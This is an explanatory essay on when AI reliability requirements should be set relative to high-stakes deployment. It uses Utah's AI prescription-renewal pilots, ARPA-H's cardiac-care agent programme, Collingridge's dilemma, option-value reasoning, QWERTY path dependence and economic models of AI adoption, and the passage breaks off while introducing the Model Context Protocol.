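# Should reliability requirements for AI be set before high-stakes deployment or scale with it?

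## What a reliability requirement is and what it means to set one early

A reliability requirement for an AI system is a rule on how dependably the system must work before anyone may use it for a given purpose, and on how that must be measured and what evidence is needed. Regulators have long set such rules for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Much of the dispute over AI is about when to set them. Some people want the rules fixed before high-stakes deployment, meaning use in which a single failure can kill, injure, or cause large or irreversible loss. Others would tighten the rules as the stakes, the models' abilities or the operating experience grow, and others still would wait for evidence of harm.

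Heart medication illustrates the problem. In January 2026, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government research funder, announced a programme to build AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions) for cardiovascular care (American Hospital Association, 2026). ARPA-H says the planned agent "writes and modifies prescriptions" for people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. It concedes on the programme's page, *ADVOCATE*, that there is not yet a clear way to ensure that such agents work safely and effectively at scale. ARPA-H has since chosen the teams, and those building the patient-facing agent must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for authorization within 24 months of their contracts. They are to work out shared evaluation standards with the agency while they build.

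A limit on how often the agent may get a dose wrong could be set early or late in that sequence. On the first day, nobody has much evidence for any particular number. In month 23 there is plenty, but the product is finished, and it would be hard not to move the number towards whatever the product already achieves.

### Reliability, capability, safety and misuse

Reliability is how dependably a system does what it should in a stated use. It is usually expressed as a failure rate, such as failures per task for a refill agent, per hour for a flight computer, or per mile for a car. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines it similarly, but specifies a time interval and conditions. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that somebody still has to decide what the definition's phrase "perform as required" means for a given job.

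Engineers often count reliability in "nines". Success 99% of the time is two nines, 99.9% is three, and 99.999% is five. For a service that handles 100,000 refill requests a year, two nines means 1,000 failures, three nines means 100, and five nines means one. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of their research on agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan judge that autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs three to five nines before the pattern of failures stops mattering. A system at the low end of that range fails a hundred times as often as one at the high end.

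Capability, unlike reliability, is whether the system can do the task at all. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at a task on each independent try. Over five tries, it has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once, so it has the capability, but only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times. A demonstration can show that the agent is capable, but a patient who relies on it to refill a prescription every month needs it to succeed every time.

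Safety is about whether a system causes harm, which it can do even when nothing has malfunctioned. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat safety as a property of a system in its surroundings, never of software alone. They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from software failing to meet its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to the requirements themselves. In the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

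The same thing could happen with a refill. Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI system renew prescriptions using a pharmacy dispensing record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that such a record does not reliably include recent kidney tests or hospital discharge notes. An agent could follow its guidelines perfectly on that record, and so meet its specification, while renewing a drug that a doctor stopped last week.

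Resistance to misuse is also separate from the failure rate, which describes ordinary users making ordinary requests, whereas an attacker looks for requests on which the system fails. Three months into the Utah pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no serious safety incidents but reported that a third-party test had found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. A requirement that covers only the failure rate would miss such vulnerabilities.

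### Four dimensions that a single rate hides

Two agents can each complete 80% of their tasks but differ in consistency. One always succeeds on the same tasks and always fails on the rest, so its operator can learn which tasks not to give it. The other has an 80% chance of success on every task, so its operator can't learn this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and averaging the results. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36.

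That score belongs to the first of four dimensions which they drew from aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control:

- Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way when it meets the same case again. An inconsistent refill agent approves a patient's request in the morning and refuses the identical request in the afternoon.
- Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions shift a little. A customer-service agent that understands "cancel my subscription" should also cope with "end my plan".
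- Predictability is whether the system can tell when it is likely to be wrong. If an agent puts its confidence at 80% across many cases, it should turn out right in about 80% of them.
- Bounded severity (Rabanser and colleagues call it "safety", in a deliberately narrow sense) is whether failures stay tolerable when they do happen. Sorting a table wrongly is a nuisance, and deleting the table may be a disaster.

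They use "accuracy" for the rate of failures and "reliability" for the nature of failures, which differs a little from engineers' usual vocabulary. A workable requirement needs both a rate and some account of what the rate leaves out, so the difference matters less than it might seem.

Severity is the hardest of the four dimensions to put in a formula. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance that an agent breaks a constraint by the average severity of its violations, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and subtract the product from 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks, although a hospital would not treat the two as equal. The researchers leave this score out of their overall average because averages hide rare catastrophes. *Reliability Engineering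 for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, also describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. It adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

Progress on one dimension of reliability also doesn't guarantee progress on another. A CSET-funded Stanford team tested more than 500 image-recognition models on five reliability metrics and found that almost every change to training improved only one metric. These models are an older kind than today's agents, so the exact result may not carry over. Still, a developer who optimizes for the metric in a rule may not improve the aspects of reliability that the rule doesn't cover.

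### The four parts of a requirement

A standard has at least four parts, which different people can set at different times: the measure, the process of building and testing, the numerical level, and the trigger that brings the rule into force. The Utah pilot illustrates all four. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, allows the company Doctronic to use its AI to renew existing prescriptions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number of eligible drugs at 192.

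The measure is what somebody counts. Utah's main measure is how often a reviewing physician agrees with the AI. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, reviewers agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended in its first five months. When the company also counted cases in which a second reviewer found the renewal appropriate, the figure rose to 97%. The system would have met a 95% requirement only under the second method. Early data from the State of Utah showed clinicians agreeing with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. That is reassuring, but because doctors differ in several cases out of a hundred, their agreement with the AI can't distinguish 99% reliability from 99.99%.

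The process covers how the developer must build, test and check the system. For example, physicians review every Doctronic prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they review every decision afterwards, and after that they check 5–10% of renewals each month. In other industries the process often ends in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

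The level is the score a system must reach. Doctronic's agreement lists benchmarks, including agreement with physicians, but sets no pass mark for any of them. In its later agreement with Legion Health, which covers psychiatric maintenance drugs, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set pass marks of more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. The state therefore settled the measure and the process before it set a number.

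A higher number does not always mean a stricter rule, either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an agreement threshold of only 95% for newer pilots in which an AI diagnoses a condition and starts treatment, which is riskier than refilling a prescription. These pilots are stricter in other ways. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription at first, and the AI may not miss a single "hard stop", a condition that requires it to hand the case to a person.

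The last element is the trigger, the event that brings a rule into force. Doctronic's lighter review was originally going to begin after 250 cases in total. The office has since changed this, and each group of medications now moves on only after 250 refills within that group and with the office's approval. Under the old trigger, refills of allergy tablets could have helped qualify the system for lighter review of blood thinner refills.

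A reliability requirement is early if it is set before the high-stakes use it governs begins, so a product launch is not always the right marker. In Utah, while a physician checks every refill, an error by the AI alone should not reach the patient. The high-stakes use begins when the AI sends refills straight to the pharmacy. A pass mark set before that step still counts as early, even though the chatbot has been talking to patients for months.

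### Three meanings of "scale with deployment"

The phrase "requirements should scale" covers three quite different proposals, and people who agree on the phrase may disagree about nearly everything else.

A graded requirement is stricter when a failure could do more harm. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a standard that nobody applies to seat-back screens. Rabanser and colleagues propose requirements for AI agents that get stricter as autonomy increases, because a human who reviews an agent's output catches some of its errors. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks might be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

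A capability trigger applies stricter requirements once a model reaches a stated level of ability, however the model is used. Several AI companies have written such triggers into frontier safety frameworks, their published policies linking the abilities of their most advanced models to safeguards. In ordinary use, a model's ability can be a poor guide to how much harm it can do. Because its mistakes can kill a patient, a weak model that controls an infusion pump can do more harm than a highly capable one that plans dinners.

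With a record-based requirement, permitted use widens as a good operating record builds up. Utah's phases work this way. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a company that misses a benchmark stops advancing rather than getting a longer timetable.

Only the last of these depends on experience from actual use. A regulator could publish a complete graded scheme tomorrow, with a failure rate for every class of harm, and it would still be an early requirement. A company can likewise write a capability trigger years before any model reaches it. A requirement can therefore be set early and still scale with deployment, unless its level has to come from the operating record, because then somebody must run the system before anybody knows what level to require.

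### The main positions, and where AI already works

The case for acting early starts from the standards societies set for people in the same jobs. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts do not oppose AI prescribing, but they want it to meet rigorous standards like those for doctors, who train and sit exams for years before they get a licence. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports their views and describes a March 2026 letter in which 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the pilot. The board's head had learned of the pilot from the news. Supporters of early requirements tend to fear lock-in, where an early choice persists because changing it has become costly. They also doubt that retrofit (altering a system already in use to meet a requirement it was not built for) will be cheap or even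 possible.

Those who favour scaling answer that a single strict rule would waste effort on harmless uses, and that starting under supervision is itself a protection. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out to the board that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. Utah's office also says it wants more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

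Advocates of waiting worry about premature constraint, meaning a requirement that governs the wrong thing or is set at the wrong level because its makers knew too little. They emphasize option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes much of this argument, although it does set conditions in advance. It argues that old rules can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm they were meant to prevent, and that delay also harms people. In a memorandum, it cites an estimate of about 125,000 US deaths a year associated with patients not taking their medication. (A quicker refill can help only some of these patients; Doctronic's co-founder attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription.) In the same memorandum, the office declined to require access to full health records, partly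 because many human prescribers work without them.

One episode from the pilot complicates the case for learning by doing. Doctronic's original list included flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that the state later removed. According to the memorandum, the concern came from public comments by members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards, who objected to the drug's inclusion. They did not need an operating record to raise that objection. A fuller consultation before the launch might well have caught the problem, although clinical reviewers had already removed several other drugs from the list by then.

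AI has moved into high-stakes work unevenly. State and federal law reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah waived its rules and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In July 2026 physicians still reviewed every Doctronic order, but the company expected to fully automate refills soon. Utah has also authorized one company's AI to diagnose and treat mild acne and another's to deliver physical therapy exercises. Utah's pilots exclude controlled substances, emergency care and unstable patients. The refill systems also cannot change the dose of a heart drug. The ARPA-H teams are building an agent to do that, and their deadline for applying to the FDA is more than a year away.

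## Acting now or waiting as a decision under uncertainty

The timing problem with the heart-drug agent is an example of a general problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, changing it has become slow and expensive. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, quote Collingridge's summary of the early stage: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

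### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

More testing would remove only part of the early ignorance. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, gives two reasons for this ignorance: young technologies keep changing, and many of their effects appear only once products that use them are in wide use. Control is lost later because other things develop around the technology, so anyone who wants to change it must change them too. For a refill agent, these might include pharmacy software, insurers' payment rules and the number of nurses a clinic employs.

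Collingridge thought the early ignorance was only partial. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, stress that similar past decisions may provide the knowledge needed to avoid a big mistake, even when nobody has yet operated the technology. The Utah board members who objected to flecainide had that sort of knowledge.

Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct rather than always regulating early. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was a mistake, and if the mistake does little damage before they put it right. As a rule of thumb, society should therefore keep more than one technical option available. When the cost of a remedy is unknown, it should choose the option with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice proves wrong. It should also prefer many small units to a few huge ones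 and keep scrutinising a technology after it is established. Collingridge knew that this flexibility has drawbacks, mainly lost economies of scale. In case studies that included nuclear power and the US space shuttle, he looked for the features that make correction hard: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure.

AI is a mixed case by these tests. A developer can send a corrected model to every clinic overnight, but if most clinics use the same model, an update can also give them all a new fault at once, which makes them resemble one very large unit.

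Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to take part in correcting it, but Genus and Stirling note that he didn't explain how to identify these people in advance or how they would get any influence.

### The value of an open choice

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published the basic result on the value of keeping a choice open. Suppose a government is considering damming a wild valley. The dam will bring a net gain of 60 if demand for power grows and a net loss of 40 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Building now is worth 10 on average. If waiting a year would reveal whether demand will grow, the government could build only if it will, and that plan is worth 30 on average. The option value of waiting is therefore 20, minus the cost of the year's delay.

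Arrow and Fisher showed that even a risk-neutral planner should mark down the benefits of an irreversible project in this way. Henry showed that a planner who replaces uncertain figures with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. Both results require that waiting brings new information and that one choice is harder to undo than the other. If the government could remove the dam for free, or if the year brought no information about demand, waiting would have no option value.

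People often cite this argument to support delaying regulation, and sometimes to support delaying deployment. It supports delaying whichever is harder to reverse, and with AI that could be either. A product becomes hard to withdraw once people depend on it, and a rule can become just as hard to withdraw. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, warns that premature regulation may fix early designs in place and protect the companies that already comply. He adds that US rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies often avoid updating their rules, which lawyers call ossification. An entrenched rule may also be too lax. Genus and Stirling recount one of Collingridge's examples, in which the findings of a single leading authority in the 1930s led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure to lead.

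The legal form of a requirement matters as well as its date, because some forms are easier to amend than others. If a hospital can switch an agent off in an afternoon but a statute on such agents would take three years to amend, holding back the statute keeps more options open. Setting a requirement early is easier to reverse than waiting when thousands of patients depend on the agent and an official can amend its licence by letter. Utah's agreements with companies are more like the licence, and the state has already changed Doctronic's trigger once.

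Dickinson prefers general law, such as liability for negligence and fraud, which judges adapt case by case. This avoids the risk that an AI-specific rule will become obsolete, but courts usually act after someone has been harmed.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator must decide today whether to set a reliability requirement for a new agent. All the figures, including those for harm, are invented and in millions of dollars.

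Waiting costs nothing today. A serious failure mode has a 50% chance of appearing later. If it does and no valid rule exists, developers will pay 50 to retrofit the system, and the public will suffer harm worth 30 in the meantime. Waiting therefore costs 0.5 × (50 + 30) = 40 on average.

Setting the full requirement today costs 10. If it covers the right thing, it prevents a later loss that averages 40. With probability q it covers the wrong thing, in which case undoing it costs another 40 and the later loss still occurs. The expected cost of the early rule is therefore 10 + 80q, which is less than the average later loss of 40 if q is below 0.375. A regulator who expects to be wrong one time in three should still act early if these are the only two choices.

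The regulator could also just require developers to measure failures in a standard way and report them, at a cost of 4. This doesn't prevent the failure mode, but people notice it sooner, and developers already have the logs and tests they need to repair it. Suppose the retrofit then costs 20 instead of 50 and the interim harm falls from 30 to 15. Measuring first costs 4 + 0.5 × (20 + 15) = 21.5 on average, which is much less than waiting. The full rule costs less only if 10 + 80q is below 21.5, so q must be below about 0.14. A regulator who expects to be wrong one time in three should now measure first.

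Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each of them matters:

| Assumption changed | Waiting | Full rule now | Measuring first | Full rule beats waiting if q is below | Full rule beats measuring if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 + 80q | 21.5 | 0.375 | 0.14 |
| Failure mode has a 10% chance, not 50% | 8 | 10 + 48q | 7.5 | never | never |
| Undoing a wrong rule costs 5, not 40 | 40 | 10 + 45q | 21.5 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
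| Interim harm is 300, not 30 (150 with measurement) | 175 | 10 + 215q | 89 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Measurement helps half as much | 40 | 10 + 80q | 32.75 | 0.375 | 0.28 |

The chance of the failure mode matters most. At 10%, waiting is better than even a rule that is certain to be right. More severe harm favours the full rule, but because measurement halves the harm in this example, a rule that is more likely wrong than right never beats measuring, however large the harm becomes. If no repair were possible after the first failure, measurement would lose that advantage. The third row shows Collingridge's remedy. When a wrong rule is easy to undo, the full rule is still justified at nearly twice the chance of being wrong.

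The example favors measurement by assuming that the measurement scheme always counts the right thing, while the full rule might cover the wrong thing. Doctronic's agreement rate depended on the counting method, so a regulator can get a measure wrong too. The example also leaves out a benefit of measurement, though, since good data should reduce q for any rule the regulator writes later. Finally, it assumes that a misdirected rule gives no protection, whereas a real one might prevent part of the loss.

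In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose much more than a reporting scheme. They argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want governments to build up their capacity now, to keep as many policy options open as they can.

### Paul David's account of timing

In the worked example, the regulator has one date on which to act. In practice, the power to influence a technology fades gradually, and the regulator may not notice it fading. Paul David, an economic historian, analysed this problem in a 1987 essay on technical standards, "Some New Standards for the Economics of Standardization in the Information Age".

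David studied technologies that become more attractive as more people use them. Each person who learned to type on a QWERTY keyboard gave employers another reason to buy QWERTY machines, and each machine they bought gave typists another reason to learn the layout. A small push early in such a contest can decide which system wins, but later even a large subsidy may fail. A public authority therefore has only a short time to influence the outcome cheaply.

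The authority also knows least while that window is open. David called such authorities "blind giants". The companies can't foresee the consequences any better. The engineers who finished the first commercially successful QWERTY typewriters did not imagine touch typing, and the rival makers of early home video recorders did not foresee how much rental shops would matter. Each group made choices that were sensible for its own purposes but constrained later users.

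If the authority changes course later, it strands the people who invested in the losing system. David called these users "angry orphans". A converter between the old and new systems can sometimes rescue them, as happened when engineers found an economical way to link direct-current supplies to alternating-current networks. With AI, the orphans could be hospitals that built their procedures around an agent that a later rule forbids, or companies that spent heavily to comply with an early rule that the regulator then dropped.

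David advised governments to try to prevent irrevocable market commitments before anyone understands the consequences, and to spend money on finding out what those consequences are. He accepted the drawback that people today go without whatever the market would have produced. How long to wait depends on how fast the relevant knowledge can improve.

David's argument applies only partly to AI reliability. Because it depends on compatibility, it fits the choice of how to measure reliability better than the choice of how much to require. Shared formats for logs, incident reports and test cases become more useful as more companies adopt them, and they are hard to replace afterwards. But two hospitals gain nothing from having agents that fail at the same rate, and a regulator can tighten the permitted rate without forcing anyone to abandon existing systems, provided those systems can reach the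 new rate.

### Models of how fast to adopt

Economists have recently built formal models of how fast society should adopt AI when it might turn out to be harmful. These models do not explicitly include reliability requirements, but they are relevant because a requirement that developers must meet before deployment slows adoption.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. The damage in each sector is proportional to how capable the new technology has become, because a more capable system does more harm when misused.

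In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society starts with a belief μ, the probability that a disaster will eventually come. While no disaster occurs, that probability falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming. In their numerical example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

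In the version of the model that they use for this example, a planner should switch a sector when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are the output of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. η is the chance that a sector can't switch back, ρ is the discount rate, and δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose for good. When η is one half, that yearly chance starts at only 0.5%.

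Sectors with little potential for damage should therefore adopt the new technology first, and the rest should follow as confidence grows. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. When Acemoglu and Lensman let damage range from one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

A better technology spreads more slowly because of the last term of the formula. With a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of about 71 if it grows at 2.6% a year and 500 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth therefore makes a permanent mistake much worse. It also makes a few years' delay matter less, because most of the benefits lie in the distant future. These long timetables depend heavily on growth rates close to the discount rate, so the 60 years is not a forecast.

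Acemoglu and Lensman identify several conditions that change the result. If the damage is smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption, although adoption should still be gradual. If regulation can prevent the misuse itself, faster adoption may be best. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology.

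They find that unregulated companies adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A uniform tax on using AI slows every sector but can't correct the order. A policy they call a regulatory sandbox can correct it by letting sectors with low potential damage adopt freely and making the others wait until a set date. This is in effect a graded requirement with a timetable, and it works only if the regulator knows roughly how much damage each sector could cause.

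In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that people discover harm only by using AI, and that they are more likely to discover it the more they use it. The model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. Society learns for certain whether AI is harmful if it adopts AI everywhere in the first period, and learns nothing if it doesn't adopt AI at all.

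Suppose b is 1, d is 4, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A regulator who can't learn should adopt only if the chance of harm, μ, is below 25%. If the regulator can learn from use and withdraw AI that proves harmful, full adoption in the first period is worth 1 − 4μ + 0.9(1 − μ), which is positive if μ is below about 39%. When μ is between 25% and about 39%, the regulator expects a loss in the first period but accepts it to learn whether to continue.

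If adoption is irreversible, learning leads optimists to start with less adoption and pessimists to start with more. With the same numbers, a regulator who puts the chance of harm at 20% would adopt AI everywhere at once without learning, but should start at about 69% of full adoption with it. A regulator who puts the chance at 26% would adopt nothing without learning, but should start at about 47% with it. Gans also models "lab learning", in which people can learn without deploying AI. Lab learning gives no reason to change the speed of reversible adoption. It favours delay when adoption is irreversible, at least for an optimist, which agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman.

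The model that fits depends on where failures show up. Gans expects lab learning to work when results carry over to real use, as they often do for drugs and building codes, and to work badly when people change their behaviour in response to the system. A developer can test a refill agent on old records to see how often it overlooks a kidney result, but that test won't show whether doctors stop checking kidney results once the agent checks them too. The first phase of the Utah pilot falls between the two kinds of learning, because the requests are real but a physician can catch the agent's errors before they reach the patient.

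Neither model establishes whether rules should come before harm at all. In separate work, Gans finds that measures applied after harm occurs, particularly liability, outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios. Acemoglu and Lensman set aside taxes imposed after a disaster, partly because the threat of them may not be credible. By then every company that can stop using the technology has stopped, and a tax can't change what the rest do. Their objection is weaker where a company can foresee having to pay and has the money, and stronger where the losses from a failure could exceed the company's assets.

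*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or wait. More uncertainty about future AI makes waiting and piloting more valuable, because the company can still decline to deploy if the news is bad. This uncertainty does not change the value of deploying now, which depends only on the average outcome. Faster progress can also favour holding back, if a system installed today would benefit little from later improvements. Deploying now becomes the better choice when the system is easy to upgrade, or when the company learns enough from full use.

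Tewari's model covers a company's profits but not harm to anyone else, so a regulator can't use it to decide when to permit deployment. But its condition for a worthwhile pilot still applies, which is that a pilot beats waiting only if what people learn from it is worth more than it costs and transfers to the larger system that comes afterwards.

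## The case for setting requirements early

A pilot keeps a choice open only if people can still change course when it ends. Supporters of early requirements doubt that they can, and they make two main arguments. The first is that early technical and contractual choices persist, changing them later costs more, and a requirement would have produced better ones from the start. The second is that people get used to the failure rate they start with and organise their work around it, and courts may eventually treat that rate as consistent with reasonable care. Each argument depends on all of its premises, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

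### Whether early choices persist

In 1980, the political theorist Langdon Winner made much the same point as Collingridge, that choices about a new technology become "strongly fixed in material equipment, economic investment, and social habit" (quoted in Leach, 2026, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*). Contracts can also fix these choices. If a hospital signs a five-year contract that allows an agent to get 2% of refills wrong, it can't insist on 0.2% in the second year unless the supplier agrees to reopen the contract.

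The best-known example of persistence is the QWERTY keyboard. In "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985), Paul David argued that QWERTY had survived even though the layout August Dvorak patented in 1936 was better. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing on Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined those experiments in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990). Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies and may well have run the tests himself. The Navy also measured its two groups of typists differently, in a way that favoured the new layout. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed to a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration, in which ten typists switched to Dvorak's keyboard. The typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their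 old speed, and then improved more slowly than QWERTY typists who got the same extra practice.

Both sides of the QWERTY debate agree that the layout persisted, but they disagree about whether anyone was worse off for it. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if a rival were much better, somebody could make money by getting people to switch, so a seriously bad default shouldn't last. This objection is good when whoever pays for the switch also benefits from it, as an employer of typists does. It is weaker for reliability, because a clinic may save money by using an unreliable agent, while the patient suffers any overdose the agent causes.

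Email is a closer comparison. The 1982 standard let a sending computer give any address as the sender's, with no check. Engineers devised checks in the 2000s and 2010s, but mail providers were free to ignore them. Google and Yahoo began requiring them from bulk senders only in February 2024, more than 40 years after the standard was published. Forged mail mostly harmed its recipients, who had no control over how senders set up their systems.

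In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use the internet as their main example of path dependence, the tendency of early choices to limit later ones. Engineers designed its first protocols for a small community of people who trusted one another. Researchers were calling for better security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself onto 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Morris was convicted, but the network's weaknesses remained as it became a commercial system. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the chance to build safety into AI may not last either, although they don't endorse any particular law.

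The Morris worm is weaker evidence than it looks. It spread largely through programming errors, guessable passwords and machines configured to trust one another, and people could fix many of these weaknesses without redesigning the internet. Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge that AI differs from the internet, since developers can test models in isolation and have more control over deployment.

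Web encryption is a counterexample. The early web sent everything in readable form, but Netscape added encryption in the mid-1990s, and most web traffic now uses it. This worked because each website could adopt encryption without waiting for any other, and because a few browser makers could pressure the remaining sites by warning users. Even so, it took about two decades. Early choices seem to persist mainly when many independent parties have to change together and nobody can make them. By this test, a model that runs on its developer's own computers is fairly easy to change, but its connections to thousands of other companies' systems are much harder.

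### Whether late changes cost more

Many engineers believe that mistakes cost far more to fix when they are found late. Barry Boehm, a software engineer, published the best-known evidence in 1976 and 1981. He found that on large projects, the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold between the first stage of work and delivery. If this were generally true, it would be a strong reason to settle requirements early.

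*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the evidence and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. One earlier report had listed nine sources as supporting studies, but only Boehm's used data from real projects.

They then tested the belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking, aviation and medical-device software. Most were small, with a median of six people working for 61 days. Developers had recorded their working time to the minute, and for every defect they had noted the phase that introduced it and the phase that removed it. Menzies and colleagues divided the time spent in each removal phase by the number of defects removed, and then checked whether later phases took significantly longer per defect. The median times in minutes were:

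| Phase that introduced the defect | Fixed at that phase's own review | Fixed in integration testing | Fixed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 14 | 13 |

None of these increases was statistically significant. The only significant increase in the study was for planning defects, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing. That is a threefold rise, whereas earlier reports had given increases of 37 to 250 times. Even among the slowest tenth of fixes, the largest increase was threefold.

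The study's data stop before delivery, which is an important gap here because a regulator who tightens a rule late requires changes to products that people already use. Menzies and colleagues mention workshops at which engineers from Toshiba and IBM put the cost of fixes after delivery at 137 and 117 times the early cost on large projects, but nobody published the underlying data. All 171 teams also used a disciplined method meant to catch defects early, and two of the researchers worked for the institute that had developed it. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may persist for some choices, such as the basic design of an aircraft carrier, while the software for its radar displays remains easy to change.

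So the difficulty of correcting a mistake probably depends less on its age than on how much other people have built on it. One example is a European rule on nanomaterials, which Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) describe in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*. In 2011 the European Commission defined a nanomaterial as a material in which at least half of the particles measure 1 to 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Manufacturers needed the classification to comply with laws on chemicals and medical devices, but no validated method existed for counting the particles, so laboratories classified identical materials differently. The EU then funded a project in which 29 partners from 11 countries evaluated more than 40 measuring techniques, wrote 23 standard procedures and built software to help laboratories choose between them.

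Faveri and colleagues contrast this with telegraphy. In the mid-19th century, countries used incompatible codes and equipment, so clerks at borders had to copy out messages by hand and resend them. Delegates from twenty countries agreed on common standards in Paris in 1865, and within a decade direct lines connected Europe's main economic centres.

They conclude that agreeing on definitions and measures early takes far less effort than reconciling them later. Their cases suggest this, but they did not measure how much effort the alternative would have taken, and each case can be read another way. The Commission defined nanomaterials early but lacked a way to measure them, which is a reason to decide how to measure reliability before setting the required level. The countries in the 1865 telegraph agreement already had working systems that didn't match, so the agreement was partly a successful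 retrofit. Those countries also all gained from being able to exchange messages, whereas a company may gain little from a stricter limit on its failures.

### Whether a requirement would have produced a better default

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a recent test of this premise. Anthropic released it in November 2024 as a standard way for AI agents to use outside tools, for example to query a database or run a command. A program that offers these tools is called an MCP server. The protocol's security history concerns misuse rather than failure rates, but it shows how people set a default for agents and what happened next.

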